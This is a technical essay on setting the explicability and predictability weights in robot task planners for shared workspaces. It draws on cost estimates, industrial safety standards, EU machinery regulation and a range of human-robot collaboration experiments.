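The plan depends on the size of the weights as well as their ratio. Suppose the designer always sets w_p to half of w_e. The planner then chooses A while w_e is below 5, B while it is between 5 and 10, and C when it is higher. When the weights are small, plan cost determines the choice. As they grow, an extra minute matters less, and the choice between B and C comes to depend on the ratio alone. Moving from B to C lowers θ by 0.1 and raises β by 0.4, so with very large weights the planner chooses C if w_p is more than a quarter of w_e. If w_p is a quarter or less, it never chooses C, however large the weights are.

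The conflict also depends on which plans the planner has found. Suppose it searches a little longer and finds plan D, which takes 12.5 minutes and has θ = 0.95 and β = 0.8. D is quicker and more explicable than C, and equally predictable, so there is no longer a reason to choose C. B and D have the same θ, so w_e doesn't affect the choice between them. D takes half a minute longer than B but has a β 0.4 higher, so the planner chooses D once w_p exceeds 1.25. Letting the planner run for longer is more useful here than finding the right ratio of weights for B and C.

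The ratio therefore matters when one plan scores better on θ and another on β, and the weights are large enough to justify the extra cost of either. If one plan scores better on both but costs more, either weight can justify the extra cost, and a designer can make up for a low w_p with a higher w_e. If the plans tie on one score, only the other weight matters. On the grid with three shortest routes, which have equal cost and explicability, any w_p above zero makes the robot go up first.

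## Why should the weights rise when people work close to the robot?

Zhang and colleagues wanted more explicable and predictable plans in close work because unexpected actions are risky there. One risk is injury, but when safety equipment works properly, a surprise mostly causes delay. Designers can estimate this delay to set a first value for each weight.

### What closeness consists of

The most important factor for w_p is how often a person's next move depends on the robot's. Suppose a worker and a robot arm assemble pumps at the same bench. When the worker finishes a part, her best next step may depend on which task the arm is about to start. If this happens thirty times an hour, she has thirty chances an hour to guess wrong. She would have none if she worked through a fixed list regardless of what the arm did, even at the same bench.

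A wrong guess about what the robot will do next disrupts a person's work more when the two share parts and space. If a worker and the robot arm both reach for the last housing in a tray, she has to pull back, put down what she is holding and find something else to do. If each has a separate tray, she may never notice that she guessed wrong.

Predictability matters more with a fast robot than with a slow one because the worker has less time to correct a wrong guess before she acts on it. If an arm turns towards the tray three seconds before it gets there, she has time to change her mind, but if it gets there in half a second, she may already be reaching.

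Contact also varies in severity. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people, distinguishes two kinds, using definitions reproduced on the safety website Certifico. In transient contact, the person can recoil from the moving part, while in quasi-static contact, the robot can clamp part of the body against something else. Foreseeing the movement matters more in quasi-static contact, because the person can't easily pull away once the contact has begun.

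Distraction differs from the other factors because a puzzling action can draw someone's attention even when nothing they do depends on that action. Zhang and colleagues were concerned about this with the tower-building robot. Distraction mainly affects w_e, while the other factors mainly affect w_p. This is a reason to lower the two weights at different rates as work becomes less close, and the 2017 remark did not include one.

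### A first estimate of the predictability weight

In the objective J, the penalty for poor predictability is w_p(1 − β). Suppose that 1 − β is also the share of the person's guesses that turn out wrong. If r decisions an hour depend on the robot's next task, and each wrong guess costs L seconds, the expected loss in seconds per hour is

r · L · (1 − β)

The penalty equals this loss when

w_p = r · L

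With 30 decisions an hour and 20 seconds lost per wrong guess (both invented numbers), w_p is 600 seconds for an hour's work. A rise in β from 0.7 to 0.9 then saves 0.2 × 600 = 120 seconds an hour, so the planner should accept a plan that takes up to 120 seconds longer. With 0.5 decisions an hour, w_p is 10 seconds and the same rise saves 2 seconds, and very few changes of plan would add less time than that.

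Plan cost is measured per job rather than per hour, so the designer has to scale the weight to the length of the job. In the earlier example, plan D's β was 0.4 higher than plan B's, and its plan cost was 30 seconds higher. Both plans take about 12 minutes. At thirty decisions an hour, the worker makes about six in that time, so w_p is about 120 seconds. D saves her about 48 seconds and adds 30 seconds of plan cost, so the planner should choose it. At 0.5 decisions an hour, D would save her less than a second, and the planner should choose B.

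Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, used the same kind of sum to choose the size of a robot's safety zone. They multiplied the rate of safety stops by the time lost to each stop, added the time lost by running the robot more slowly, and recommended the zone with the lowest total. They didn't have to guess the rate, unlike in the estimate above, because they recorded how people moved around the robot over several shifts and counted how many stops each candidate zone would have caused.

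### Why metres are a poor guide

Distance affects w_p only through the number of decisions and the consequences of getting them wrong, because the formula has no term for distance itself. Three invented cases show that distance can be a misleading guide to both.

| Setting | Distance | Dependent decisions per hour | Loss per wrong guess | w_p for an hour's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker and robot arm take parts from one tray | 1 m | 30 | 20 s | 600 s |
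| Worker at a bench beside a fenced welding robot | 2 m | 0.5 | 20 s | 10 s |
| Remote operator uses one arm to pass parts to another, autonomous arm | 300 km | 60 | 15 s | 900 s |

The worker beside the fence is almost as near to the robot as the one who shares a tray with it, but she only has to know roughly when it will need more material. The autonomous arm can't hurt the remote operator, who still has to judge every minute whether it is about to take a part or do something else.

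Real factories have the same problem. In the two production cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, some of the people who came near the robot were working with it and others were just passing through. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by position alone, so they had to add activity recognition to their camera system. A planner that raised w_p whenever somebody came within two metres would sacrifice other goals to be predictable to people who were just passing through.

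### Where the estimate can go wrong

The weakest assumption is that 1 − β equals the error rate. β averages over every action in the plan, but the worker needs a forecast only when she has a decision to make. In the earlier plan with 24 actions and a β of 0.8, five of the 25 forecasts fail. If the worker makes six decisions during the plan, the failed forecasts could affect none of them or as many as five, so her error rate could be anything from 0 to 83 percent with the same β.

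The labels also don't specify which box the robot will collect, so β can understate the worker's errors. It can also overstate them, because inexplicable actions lower β even if she foresaw the next task. "No idea" also usually counts as a failed forecast, although someone with no idea may just wait a moment, which could be much less harmful than acting on a wrong guess. If a designer can measure the error rate at the decisions themselves, that rate is better than 1 − β.

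The formula also assumes that people keep guessing however often they are wrong. Suppose the worker can avoid a wrong guess by waiting 8 seconds to see what the arm does. If a wrong guess wastes 20 seconds, waiting is better whenever she would be wrong more than 40 percent of the time. Raising β from 0.3 to 0.5 would then save nothing, because she would wait at every decision in both cases, but the formula would still give a saving of 120 seconds an hour. Greater predictability would save her time only once β exceeded 0.6, when guessing would become better than waiting.

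An average loss can also hide differences between errors. If one in fifty wrong guesses ruins a casting and the rest waste a few seconds each, a plan that prevents many of the minor errors could look better than one that prevents the serious one. The designer would do better to estimate r and L separately for the two kinds of decision.

Finally, the sum counts a second of the worker's time as equal to a second of the robot's. If extra plan cost delays only the robot, a wrong guess delays only the worker, and her time is worth three times as much as the robot's, w_p should be 1,800 robot-seconds instead of 600. If the planner measures cost in battery charge, the designer also needs to decide how much charge a second of her time is worth.

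### The same estimate for explicability

For w_e, the loss comes from interruptions. A worker sees the robot do something odd, stops to work out whether it has gone wrong, and then has to find her place again. The rate depends on how many of the robot's actions she sees and how often a puzzling one makes her stop:

w_e = (actions seen per hour) × (chance that a puzzling action interrupts) × (loss per interruption)

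Suppose she sees 120 actions an hour, a tenth of the puzzling ones make her stop, and she loses 30 seconds each time. Then w_e is 360 seconds for an hour's work, and raising θ from 0.8 to 0.95 saves her 54 seconds. The main assumption is that 1 − θ equals the share of actions that puzzle this particular worker, which may not hold if other people supplied the labels.

With these numbers, each puzzling action loses an average of 3 seconds, however long the plan is. The designer can therefore keep long plans from diluting the penalty by adding 3 seconds to it for every action the labelling model predicts will puzzle people.

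The worker beside the fenced robot may see as many of its actions as someone who shares a tray with it. Her w_e could be 360 seconds while her w_p is 10 seconds. A remote supervisor would see fewer odd actions but might lose far more time on each, for instance by sending an engineer to look. So w_e need not fall with distance.

The two estimates can overlap, because an action like the rover's unexplained drive back lowers both scores. If the worker loses half a minute to such an action, the designer should count the loss under only one weight, since counting it under both would penalise the action twice for the same delay.

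### What safety rules already secure

Both estimates rightly exclude injury. If the planner treated a crushed hand as just a very large L, it could accept a small chance of one in return for enough saved time. Engineers instead handle injury with safety functions that limit the robot whatever its plan.

ISO's *Robotics* (2025), better known as ISO 10218-2, sets the current requirements for complete industrial robot installations. This edition includes most of ISO/TS 15066. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative, and an application includes the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding machinery as well as the robot. Closeness is similarly a property of the work.

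The machinery-safety company IBF Solutions lists three types of collaboration in the standard: hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. In hand-guided control, a person steers the robot directly, so there is little to predict. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that separation monitoring prevents contact by slowing the robot as a person approaches, while force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard it can be.

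In the cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, a laser scanner watches two zones. The robot slows down steadily as a person crosses the outer zone and stops when the person enters the inner one. They calculate the minimum radius of the inner zone as

R = v·t + v_h·(t + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C

Here v is the robot's speed, t is the reaction time of the safety system, a is the robot's braking deceleration, v_h is the speed of the approaching person, and C is a margin for measurement error and late detection. The first and third terms are the distance the robot covers before it stops, and the second is the distance the person covers in that time. Parma and colleagues used a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s², a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a margin of 0.25 m. With these values, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s needs about 0.94 m of separation, and a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 1.48 m.

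This formula does not depend on what the person expects. It allows for somebody walking straight at the robot at any moment, so it protects people who have no idea what the robot is about to do. Distance is the right quantity for this purpose, but a poor one for setting w_p.

Force limiting is based instead on how much contact the body can tolerate. According to *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, published by the German accident insurers (DGUV), researchers derived limits for impact, clamping force and pressure on different parts of the body from injury data and a study of people's pain thresholds. ISO's annex on contact limits is guidance, whereas its annex on separation distance is binding. A bump within the limits shouldn't injure anyone, but it could still make a worker flinch or drop a part.

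The standard has sections on warning devices and unexpected start-up, but none of its headings concerns whether operators can foresee the robot's next task. It also excludes household robots and robots in places open to the public, and it does not deal with the driving hazards of arms mounted on mobile platforms. It therefore does not cover the robot that darkens a room, or some of what a mobile robot does in a warehouse.

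### A legal duty to communicate planned actions

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires manufacturers to adapt some machines so that each communicates its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why". Communicating what the machine is going to do resembles predictability, and communicating why resembles explicability.

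The duty applies only "where relevant", and only to machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". A planner that always works from the same model may well not count as self-evolving, while one that keeps retraining its labelling model on the workers around it seems more likely to count. Because the duty concerns communication, a manufacturer could probably satisfy it with a screen or a spoken announcement and leave both weights at zero. A clear announcement would also reduce wrong guesses, so changing the plan would achieve less.

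For machinery in general, the European Union requires manufacturers to minimise operators' psychological stress and to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which working next to an unpredictable robot can demand. Manufacturers must also adapt their precautions against dangerous contact and stress to whether people and machines only share a space or also interact. The control system of self-evolving machinery must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space, so the planner can only choose among plans that stay inside that space, however high a designer sets w_p.

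The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. An amendment of July 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026) did not change that date, as a Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The amendment obliges the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and will cover AI that is a safety component or is itself a machinery product, so a planner that only decides the order of tasks may not be affected.

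Meeting ISO 10218-2 does not establish that a robot meets the new duty. The European version of the standard includes a table that matches its clauses to the legal requirements of the 2006 directive, which the regulation replaces.

### Does a certified stop make predictability unnecessary?

Even if the safety system always stops the robot in time to prevent injury, people still need to foresee what the robot will do, because wrong predictions cause delays. When a worker steps into the protective zone because she wrongly thinks the arm has finished there, the robot stops, and then it has to restart and get back up to speed. The weight w_p measures these delays.

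These delays can be large. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot whose stop zone grows and shrinks with the robot's speed to avoid needless stops. Safety monitoring still added 11 percent to total production time. Bajrami and colleagues reduced the safety distance in one of their two cells from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity across both cells rose by an average of 9 percent.

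Greater predictability could recover only part of such losses, because it would not prevent interruptions by passers-by or by workers who have to enter the zone anyway. If stops and slowdowns add 11 percent to an hour of undisturbed work, or about 400 seconds, and a quarter of this is due to wrong guesses, then wrong guesses add about 100 seconds. A worker who makes 30 decisions an hour guesses wrong nine times if β is 0.7, so each wrong guess would lose about 11 seconds of production, more than half of the 20 seconds assumed earlier. The quarter is an assumption, as neither study measured how much of the lost time was due to wrong guesses.

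A designer could also try to avoid stops by making the robot dodge. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds of work near a moving person. A standard controller, which can slow down or stop the robot but can't take it off its path, completed 41 laps of the task. A controller that could swerve completed 994, but the robot strayed far from its path, and they warn that such deviations could confuse the operator. Their second design, which keeps the robot within set limits around the path, reduced the average deviation by 63 percent. The person in the simulation was a recording and couldn't react to the robot, so the results don't show whether swerving would lead to more wrong guesses.

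Better forecasts save time only if people act on them. In *Dominance and Movement Cues of Robot Motion*, Reinhardt, Pereira and colleagues had 25 people assemble card sandwiches at a table while a robot arm poured imaginary seasoning over the sandwiches. The robot took about 125 seconds to finish when it backed off and stopped whenever a collision was possible, compared with 80 seconds when it carried on regardless. When the robot stopped, 22 participants kept working and three moved back to let it through. Most would presumably have kept working even if they had known exactly where the arm was going next. A designer counting the decisions that depend on the robot's next task should therefore include only those in which knowing the task would change what the worker does.

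## What have experiments in shared workspaces found?

The right weights depend on how badly an odd or unforeseen action affects the people near the robot. Experiments at close range provide some evidence on this, although most varied how a robot arm moved, not which tasks it did or in what order.

### Explicable plans on video

In the block-stacking study, Zhang and colleagues tested whether people find explicable task plans easier to understand. They wrote and labelled plans by hand for 23 problems, all with towers three blocks high, and turned them into about 15,000 training examples by renaming the blocks. They then tested the planner on eight new problems with towers of three to five blocks. In one of these, a heavy block stood on the left of the table. The plan that took the least effort left it there and put two light blocks on top. The explicable plan also moved the heavy block, which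 took more effort.

The 13 participants watched videos of both plans for each problem and labelled every action. They could name a purpose for 97.3 percent of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8 percent in the lowest-cost plans. After labelling each plan, they rated how comprehensible it was. The explicable plans averaged 9.65 out of 10 and the lowest-cost plans averaged 6.92. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

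In a plan of ten actions, that gap means about two fewer puzzling actions. If a nearby worker loses 3 seconds on average to each one, as assumed earlier, the explicable plan saves her about 6 seconds, so it is worth choosing if it takes less than 6 seconds longer. But the 3 seconds is still an assumption, because Zhang and colleagues measured how well participants understood the plans, and the participants had no work of their own for the robot to interrupt.

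The ratings are also not fully independent of the labels, because someone who has just failed to find a purpose for a fifth of a plan's actions is likely to give that plan a low score. A group that only watched and rated the plans would have been a useful check.

### Paths people can foresee

Koppenborg, Nickel and colleagues came closer to measuring a harmful effect in *Effects of movement speed and predictability in human–robot collaboration* (2017). They had participants work with an industrial robot in virtual reality and varied its speed and the predictability of its path. People performed worse when the path was less predictable, and they reported higher task load and more anxiety when the robot moved faster.

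A drop in performance is the kind of loss that w_p should represent. However, anticipating the robot's task is different from anticipating its path. A worker may know that the arm is about to fetch a housing without knowing which way it will swing, or she may recognise the swing without knowing what the arm will pick up. A task planner with a high w_p makes the choice of task easier to anticipate but leaves the path to the motion planner.

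Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction*, measured how much a robot's performance can suffer when it follows a foreseeable path. Forty-eight people sat at a table sorting small parts while a real robot arm carried cubes across the same space. In one condition, the arm kept to a fixed path and slowed down or stopped when the person was in the way. In the other, it recalculated its route twenty times a second to go around the person. Both conditions used the same separation rule.

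The arm took 20.0 seconds per cube on the fixed path and 11.8 seconds when it could change its route. Participants ranked the versions from 1 (safest) to 4, and the fixed path had an average rank of 2.15, compared with 2.77 for the changing route. Heart rates and ratings of anxiety did not differ significantly between the two. The robot therefore took 70 percent longer for a modest gain on one measure. Even that gain may not come from predictability, because the arm also moved more slowly on the fixed path. The researchers recorded the robot's output but not the person's, so the comparison leaves out any time that participants saved by knowing where the arm would go.

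The other two versions slowed the arm further whenever the participant's heart rate rose. On the fixed path, people felt slightly less safe as a result, rating their safety 4.08 out of 5 on average instead of 4.31. Tusseyeva and colleagues suspect that the more frequent stops made people nervous. Low explicability may be part of the reason, since nobody at the table could see why the arm was slowing down.

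An unpredictable robot may also tire people even when nothing goes wrong. Rocking Robots' *Unpredictable robot movements lead to human discomfort* describes a virtual experiment at Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan in which people had a sustained reaction to uncertain robot motion, which the researchers interpret as heightened alertness. The estimate w_p = r · L includes only the time people lose at decisions, so it is too low if people also stay tense between decisions.

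### When matching expectations is not enough

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, designed a task in which people had to act on what the robot was doing. Eighteen participants each filled tea orders with a robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the participant collected the ingredients that went with that colour. Each person worked with three types of motion:

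- Functional motion reached the cup without hitting anything, often by a roundabout route.
- Predictable motion went straight to the cup, as someone who knew the target would expect. This is explicability as defined here.
- Legible motion exaggerated the reach to one side to make it clear which cup the robot was after.

All the reaches took the same time. The critical trial was the third of four orders, when the two remaining cups stood close together and far from the robot. The researchers measured how long participants took to name the right cup or reach for the right ingredients. Legible motion shortened this time by 33 percent compared with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with it. Participants were slowest with functional motion, but the gap was larger than an ordinary planner would usually produce, because the researchers had deliberately picked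 the least legible reach from a small set.

Dragan and colleagues attribute the result to the ambiguity of direct reaches. When two cups stand close together, a direct reach for either one starts out almost the same. By the time the target is clear, the arm has nearly arrived, and the partner has had little time to plan or begin her own part.

Task plans can cause the same problem, as on the grid with three shortest routes. All three routes are equally explicable, so raising w_e wouldn't help a partner who needs early notice of which one the robot will take.

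The tea experiment tested either legibility or predictability, depending on what counts as the job. In a single reach, the cup is the goal, and the participant had to infer it. But participants knew that the larger job was to fill four orders, and in that job the cup is the next step. The result therefore supports giving people early notice of the next task, although the robot gave that notice by bending its reach rather than by changing the order of its tasks.

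One participant noticed that the robot took the cups in the same sequence each time. In his last round he knew the right cup almost at once, even though the robot was using functional motion. He is only one person, but his case suggests that a task plan with a foreseeable order could make legible motion unnecessary.

Not all of the time saved in recognising the cup carried over to the finished order. Total task time was shorter with legible motion for 15 of the 18 participants, but the average difference from predictable motion was not significant (p = 0.27). In the videos, some people who had guessed correctly hesitated and looked back at the robot to make sure. A designer who estimates L from how soon people know the next task could therefore set w_p too high. Timing the whole job would give a better estimate.

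In the first order, when the cups stood far apart, legible and predictable motion did equally well. This fits the idea that extra clarity helps only when the robot's goal might otherwise be unclear.

### Why ratings may not separate the two measures

Dragan and colleagues also asked participants how well the robot's reaches matched their expectations. The researchers had expected the direct reach to score higher, but people tended to rate the legible one higher. Ratings of predictability and legibility were very strongly correlated, at 0.91. Some participants even said, incorrectly, that the direct reach started towards the wrong cup.

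In a follow-up, 16 people watched videos online without having to work out which cup the robot was reaching for. They chose the direct reach as closer to what they had expected about 70 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that people who must coordinate with a robot come to see whatever helps them as natural.

This complicates setting w_e and w_p from workers' opinions. Someone who shares a tray with a robot and says it behaves as expected may mean that it is easy to work with. A bystander who says the same is more likely to be describing explicability. The two scores could then seem more closely related at close range than they are, simply because people there use the same words for both.

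### Changing the order of tasks

Fisac and colleagues' approach is closer to what w_p does, because their robot changed the order in which it visited its targets. Besides the online experiment, they ran an in-person study with physical robots. Across the two studies, robots that planned to be t-predictable did better on objective and subjective measures of collaboration than robots that planned only for efficiency. This is some of the most relevant evidence for a positive w_p in close work, because it concerns task order and the people had a reason to look ahead.

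It doesn't show how large w_p should be. To find that out, an experimenter would need to test robots that accept different amounts of extra plan cost for predictability, and find the point at which the whole team stops getting faster.

### Speed, size and clearance

Predictability may matter more when a robot moves fast, because people have less time to correct a wrong guess. Haney, Ammons and Choi (2025), in *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction*, tested speed in a room with virtual scenery projected on its walls and floor. Their 56 participants had all worked in manufacturing, warehousing or a stockroom. Each person moved five blue objects to a tray while a virtual arm across the table moved five red ones, and the layout forced the paths of the person and the arm to cross.

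The researchers varied the arm's size, speed and number of joints, giving 27 combinations. The table compares the slowest and fastest speeds.

| Measure | 60 degrees per second | 180 degrees per second |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise, from 1 to 6 | 1.19 | 1.65 |
| Fear, from 1 to 6 | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| Trust, from 0 to 100 | 90.5 | 89.2 |
| Workload score | 38.2 | 47.5 |

Speed also affected how predictable people said the robot was, but it had no significant effect on how long they took or how fast they moved their hands. The size of the arm affected their performance more. People needed 15.1 seconds with the smallest arm and 16.5 with the medium one, perhaps because the small arm was easier to avoid.

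The estimate of w_p suggests one explanation for why participants took no longer when the robot moved faster. They always knew that the robot would take a red object, and their own task didn't depend on which one. They had to avoid the arm but had few other decisions to get wrong, so a faster robot could surprise them more without slowing them down. The surprise was also mild, and everyone knew that a virtual arm couldn't hurt them.

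People may even like a robot's high speed for other reasons. In *Relationship between acceptance of collaborative robots and stress* (2024), 25 people did an assembly task with a real robot at low and high speed. At high speed, they believed they could work faster and be more productive, but they also reported a higher workload.

In *Collaborative Meat Processing in Virtual Reality* (2018), people preferred a large industrial robot that slowed down gradually as it approached them to one that approached faster and braked abruptly. A gradual slowdown gives a person more warning of where the robot will stop.

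Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, found a less favourable reaction to slowing down. Their robot arm moved out of the way when a person came near, either speeding up or slowing down as it did. The 111 participants tried both versions, at a short and a long clearance. They judged the slowing arm more hesitant, weaker, more fragile and rougher.

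The two results are compatible if people interpret the same change of speed differently depending on the situation. A robot that slows as it approaches you seems to have noticed you, whereas one that slows while getting out of your way may seem unsure what to do. If so, a designer can't score a movement for explicability without knowing what the person thinks the robot is responding to.

### Robots that announce their actions

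A robot can also help people anticipate its next action by announcing it. In *A Virtual Sandbox Approach to Studying the Effect of Augmented Communication*, Arntz, Eimler and Hoppe (2021) had 80 people make pin-on badges with a robot arm in virtual reality. Each person shared the job's nine steps with the robot. For half the participants, a text panel explained what the robot was doing, coloured lights warned of errors and collisions, and the arm made gestures, such as pointing at the object the person needed next. The other half worked with the same robot without these signals.

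| Average over ten minutes | With signals | Without signals |
|---|---|---|
| Badges made | 8.2 | 6.15 |
| Collisions with the arm | 53.6 | 118.8 |
| Perceived safety, from 1 to 5 | 3.33 | 3.17 |

The robot achieved a large improvement, with a third more output and less than half as many collisions, without adopting a less efficient plan. If announcements work this well in a given workplace, w_p can be lower there.

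But the signals gave people information about the robot and also showed beginners what to do next. One message, for instance, was that the robot was waiting for the participant to turn the platform. Arntz and colleagues acknowledge that people in the other group had to work out the procedure for themselves. Some of the extra badges may therefore reflect training that an experienced worker wouldn't need. A third group, with instructions for the person but no information about the robot, would have separated the two effects.

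The collision figures are also hard to apply to a real workbench. Without signals, people hit the arm about twelve times a minute, which nobody would do with an arm they could feel. Arntz and colleagues therefore expect a smaller difference in real work.

Participants also spent an average of 253 seconds, or 42 percent of the session, looking at the text panel. Those who looked at it longer didn't make significantly more badges or have significantly fewer collisions. The lights and gestures may have told participants much of what they needed to know, or a quick glance at the text may have been enough. The researchers tested all three signals together, so their effects can't be separated. The time spent reading matters in jobs where people have to watch their hands, because a predictable plan requires no reading.

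### Students and workers

Most of the evidence on these effects comes from people who don't work with robots. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (Bassi, Orso and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 studies published up to April 2024. Of these, 44 took place in laboratories and the other two in a food company and in manufacturing enterprises. At least 61 of the 1,031 participants were workers, and at least 436 were students or researchers. The original papers didn't give a profession for about half of the participants.

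This could bias estimates of the weights in either direction. Beginners probably guess wrong more often than experienced workers, so an experiment with students could make w_p look too high. But experienced workers may rely on the robot's routine so heavily that they stop checking, and then an exception could cause them more trouble than it would cause a cautious beginner. For explicability, a beginner may have few firm expectations for the robot to violate.

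The participants in the study by Haney and colleagues are a partial exception. They had an average of three years' experience in the type of work, but only nine of the 56 had worked with robots. Bajrami and colleagues chose safety zones using recordings from real factory production cells, but these show where people walked, not what they expected the robot to do.

### Task plans, motion and distance

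Sorting the experiments by what the researchers changed shows how few of them bear directly on a task planner's weights.

| What the researchers varied | Nearest notion | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Which blocks the robot moved | Explicability | Zhang and colleagues |
| Order of the robot's targets | Predictability | Fisac and colleagues |
| Whether people could foresee the arm's path | Predictability, but of motion | Koppenborg and colleagues; Tusseyeva and colleagues |
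| Shape of a reach | Explicability and legibility | Dragan and colleagues |
| Signals about the robot's actions | Predictability and explanation, with no change of plan | Arntz and colleagues |
| Speed, size or clearance | None of the three directly | Haney and colleagues; Lopez and colleagues |

Motion experiments are still relevant because they show that people at close range lose time when they can't tell what the robot will do next. But they can't provide a value for w_p, because an arm that swings unexpectedly to the left may delay someone by half a second, while one that starts the wrong task may disrupt the next minute of her work.

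The 2017 remark also includes the claim that predictability is worth more in close work than at a distance, which an experiment confined to close work can't test. Suppose a predictable plan saves 40 seconds for a worker at the bench and 38 seconds for a supervisor in another building. Every experiment at the bench would find a benefit, but the advice to weigh predictability differently in the two settings would still be wrong. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare more and less predictable plans in both settings.

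Lopez and colleagues came closest to this among the experiments above, since they combined two clearances with two speed profiles. The larger clearance made no significant difference to workload, which weakly supports the argument that metres are a poor guide to the weights. The support is weak because both clearances kept the person beside the robot, workload was low throughout, and neither speed profile was designed to be harder to foresee. Story, Webb and colleagues (2022), in *Do Speed and Proximity Affect Human-Robot Collaboration with an Industrial Robot Arm?*, also varied proximity and speed, with 83 people from Cranfield University and a BAE Systems site. They too studied workload and trust, and did not vary predictability.

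Dragan and colleagues' conclusions suggest a better division than near and far. They propose that functional motion may be enough where people neither coordinate with the robot nor work near it, that predictable motion is best where people work near it but don't need to coordinate, and that legible motion is best where they do need to coordinate. On this view, being near the robot is a reason for explicability, and having to act on its next move is a reason for early notice. This agrees with the separate estimates of w_e and w_p, but it is a conjecture, because everyone who filled tea orders both worked close to the robot and had to coordinate with it.

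A modified tea task could test this in one building. Half the participants would get the list of cups in advance and could ignore the robot, while the other half would have to watch it. In each half, some would work with a robot that took the cups in an obvious order and the rest with one that didn't. If predictability matters because people act on what they expect the robot to do next, the obvious order should save much more time for participants without the list.

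Such an experiment would have to be large. If each participant sees only one condition and the benefit disappears for people with the list, detecting the difference between the two benefits takes about four times as many participants as detecting the benefit in one setting. The number doubles because there are four groups instead of two, and doubles again because comparing two differences adds noise. Arntz and colleagues used 80 people for a single comparison, so this experiment would need about 320. If the benefit only halved, it would need nearly 1,300. Having each person try several conditions would reduce these numbers, but participants might then apply what they learned about the robot's behaviour in one condition to the next.

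## Does predictability matter when the person is far away?

The best argument for a low w_p at a distance is that predictability no longer applies once a plan is over. Accepting a higher plan cost to raise β doesn't help an engineer who only reads the log of a finished job. She can still lose ten minutes over an action that makes no sense, so explicability still matters. If Zhang and colleagues had someone like her in mind, they were right to single out predictability as the quality that may not matter much. They also mention defence uses in which a designer would want unpredictable plans because they can confuse an enemy.

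The argument doesn't cover people who supervise a robot remotely in real time, since some of them have to act on what it does next.

### Nobody watching, a later review, live supervision

If nobody ever sees what a robot does, both weights should be zero and the planner can minimise plan cost alone. But somebody usually reads the log when a job goes wrong. Suppose an engineer reviews one job in fifty and spends five minutes on each puzzling action. The average loss is six seconds per puzzling action, twice the three seconds assumed earlier for a worker at the bench. A robot that works almost unobserved could therefore need a higher w_e than one on a busy bench, even though its w_p is zero.

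Someone who sees only the result of a robot's work can't be puzzled by actions that left no trace. Chakraborti and colleagues note in their taxonomy that a robot can stay explicable by keeping unexpected actions out of the observer's sight. If a manager sees only the finished tower, the planner should penalise odd-looking towers but not odd ways of building them.

A reviewer and a live watcher can also disagree about how explicable the same plan is, because later actions can change whether a move seems to make sense. In the rover example, the live labeller could explain the drive to another cell but not the drive back, so θ was 3/4. A reviewer with the whole log would see that the rover made the trip without observing anything. She would probably find both moves pointless, which would make θ 1/2. If people will mostly review a robot's work afterwards, the designer should train the labelling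 model on labels from people who have seen complete plans.

Sreedharan and colleagues call it "debatable" whether predictability is useful when someone reviews the robot's actions afterwards, but only where the observer can see everything the robot did. If the log has gaps, the reviewer has to work out which of several plans the robot followed, and a plan that leaves fewer possibilities makes this easier. Keeping a better log would usually take less work than changing the plan.

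Live remote supervision is different because the robot still has steps of its plan to carry out. As at the bench, the right w_p depends on how often the supervisor has to act on those steps. A supervisor who has to decide whether to stop the robot may need predictability badly, while one who looks in once an hour and never intervenes needs it hardly more than the engineer with the log does.

### Explaining a plan instead of changing it

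A robot can also make sense to a distant person by explaining its plan. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes MEGA, a planner that weighs explanation against explicability. In the paper's example, a robot searches a damaged building while its commander, outside, has a map from before the collapse. The robot has to photograph a certain spot. The commander expects it to take a route that rubble now blocks, and she doesn't know that collapsed walls have opened another way through.

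The plan that takes the robot the least work is to use the new opening. It would then have to tell the commander about three changes to her map: two passages that are now open and one that is blocked. It could instead clear the rubble from a different corridor and follow a route closer to what she expected. This takes more work, but the robot would have to tell her only about the blocked passage.

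An explanation in MEGA is a list of corrections to the person's model. The planner considers only combinations of plan and explanation that leave the plan optimal in the corrected model. From these it picks the one that minimises

|E| + α · (cost(π) − cost*)

where |E| is the number of corrections, cost(π) is the cost of the plan in the robot's model, and cost* is the cost of the robot's cheapest plan.

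In MEGA, a high α penalises extra plan cost heavily, so the planner keeps to a low-cost plan and explains more. In the 2017 objective of Zhang and colleagues, α multiplied the distance from the expected plan, so a high α led to more explicable plans. Copying a large value from one planner to the other would therefore have the opposite of the intended effect. Dividing MEGA's whole objective by α makes it easier to compare α with w_e, because it shows that the planner accepts up to 1/α in extra plan cost to avoid one correction.

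The commander should end up satisfied whatever α is, because the plan has to be optimal in her corrected model. The value of α determines whether the robot adapts its plan to her expectations or corrects those expectations.

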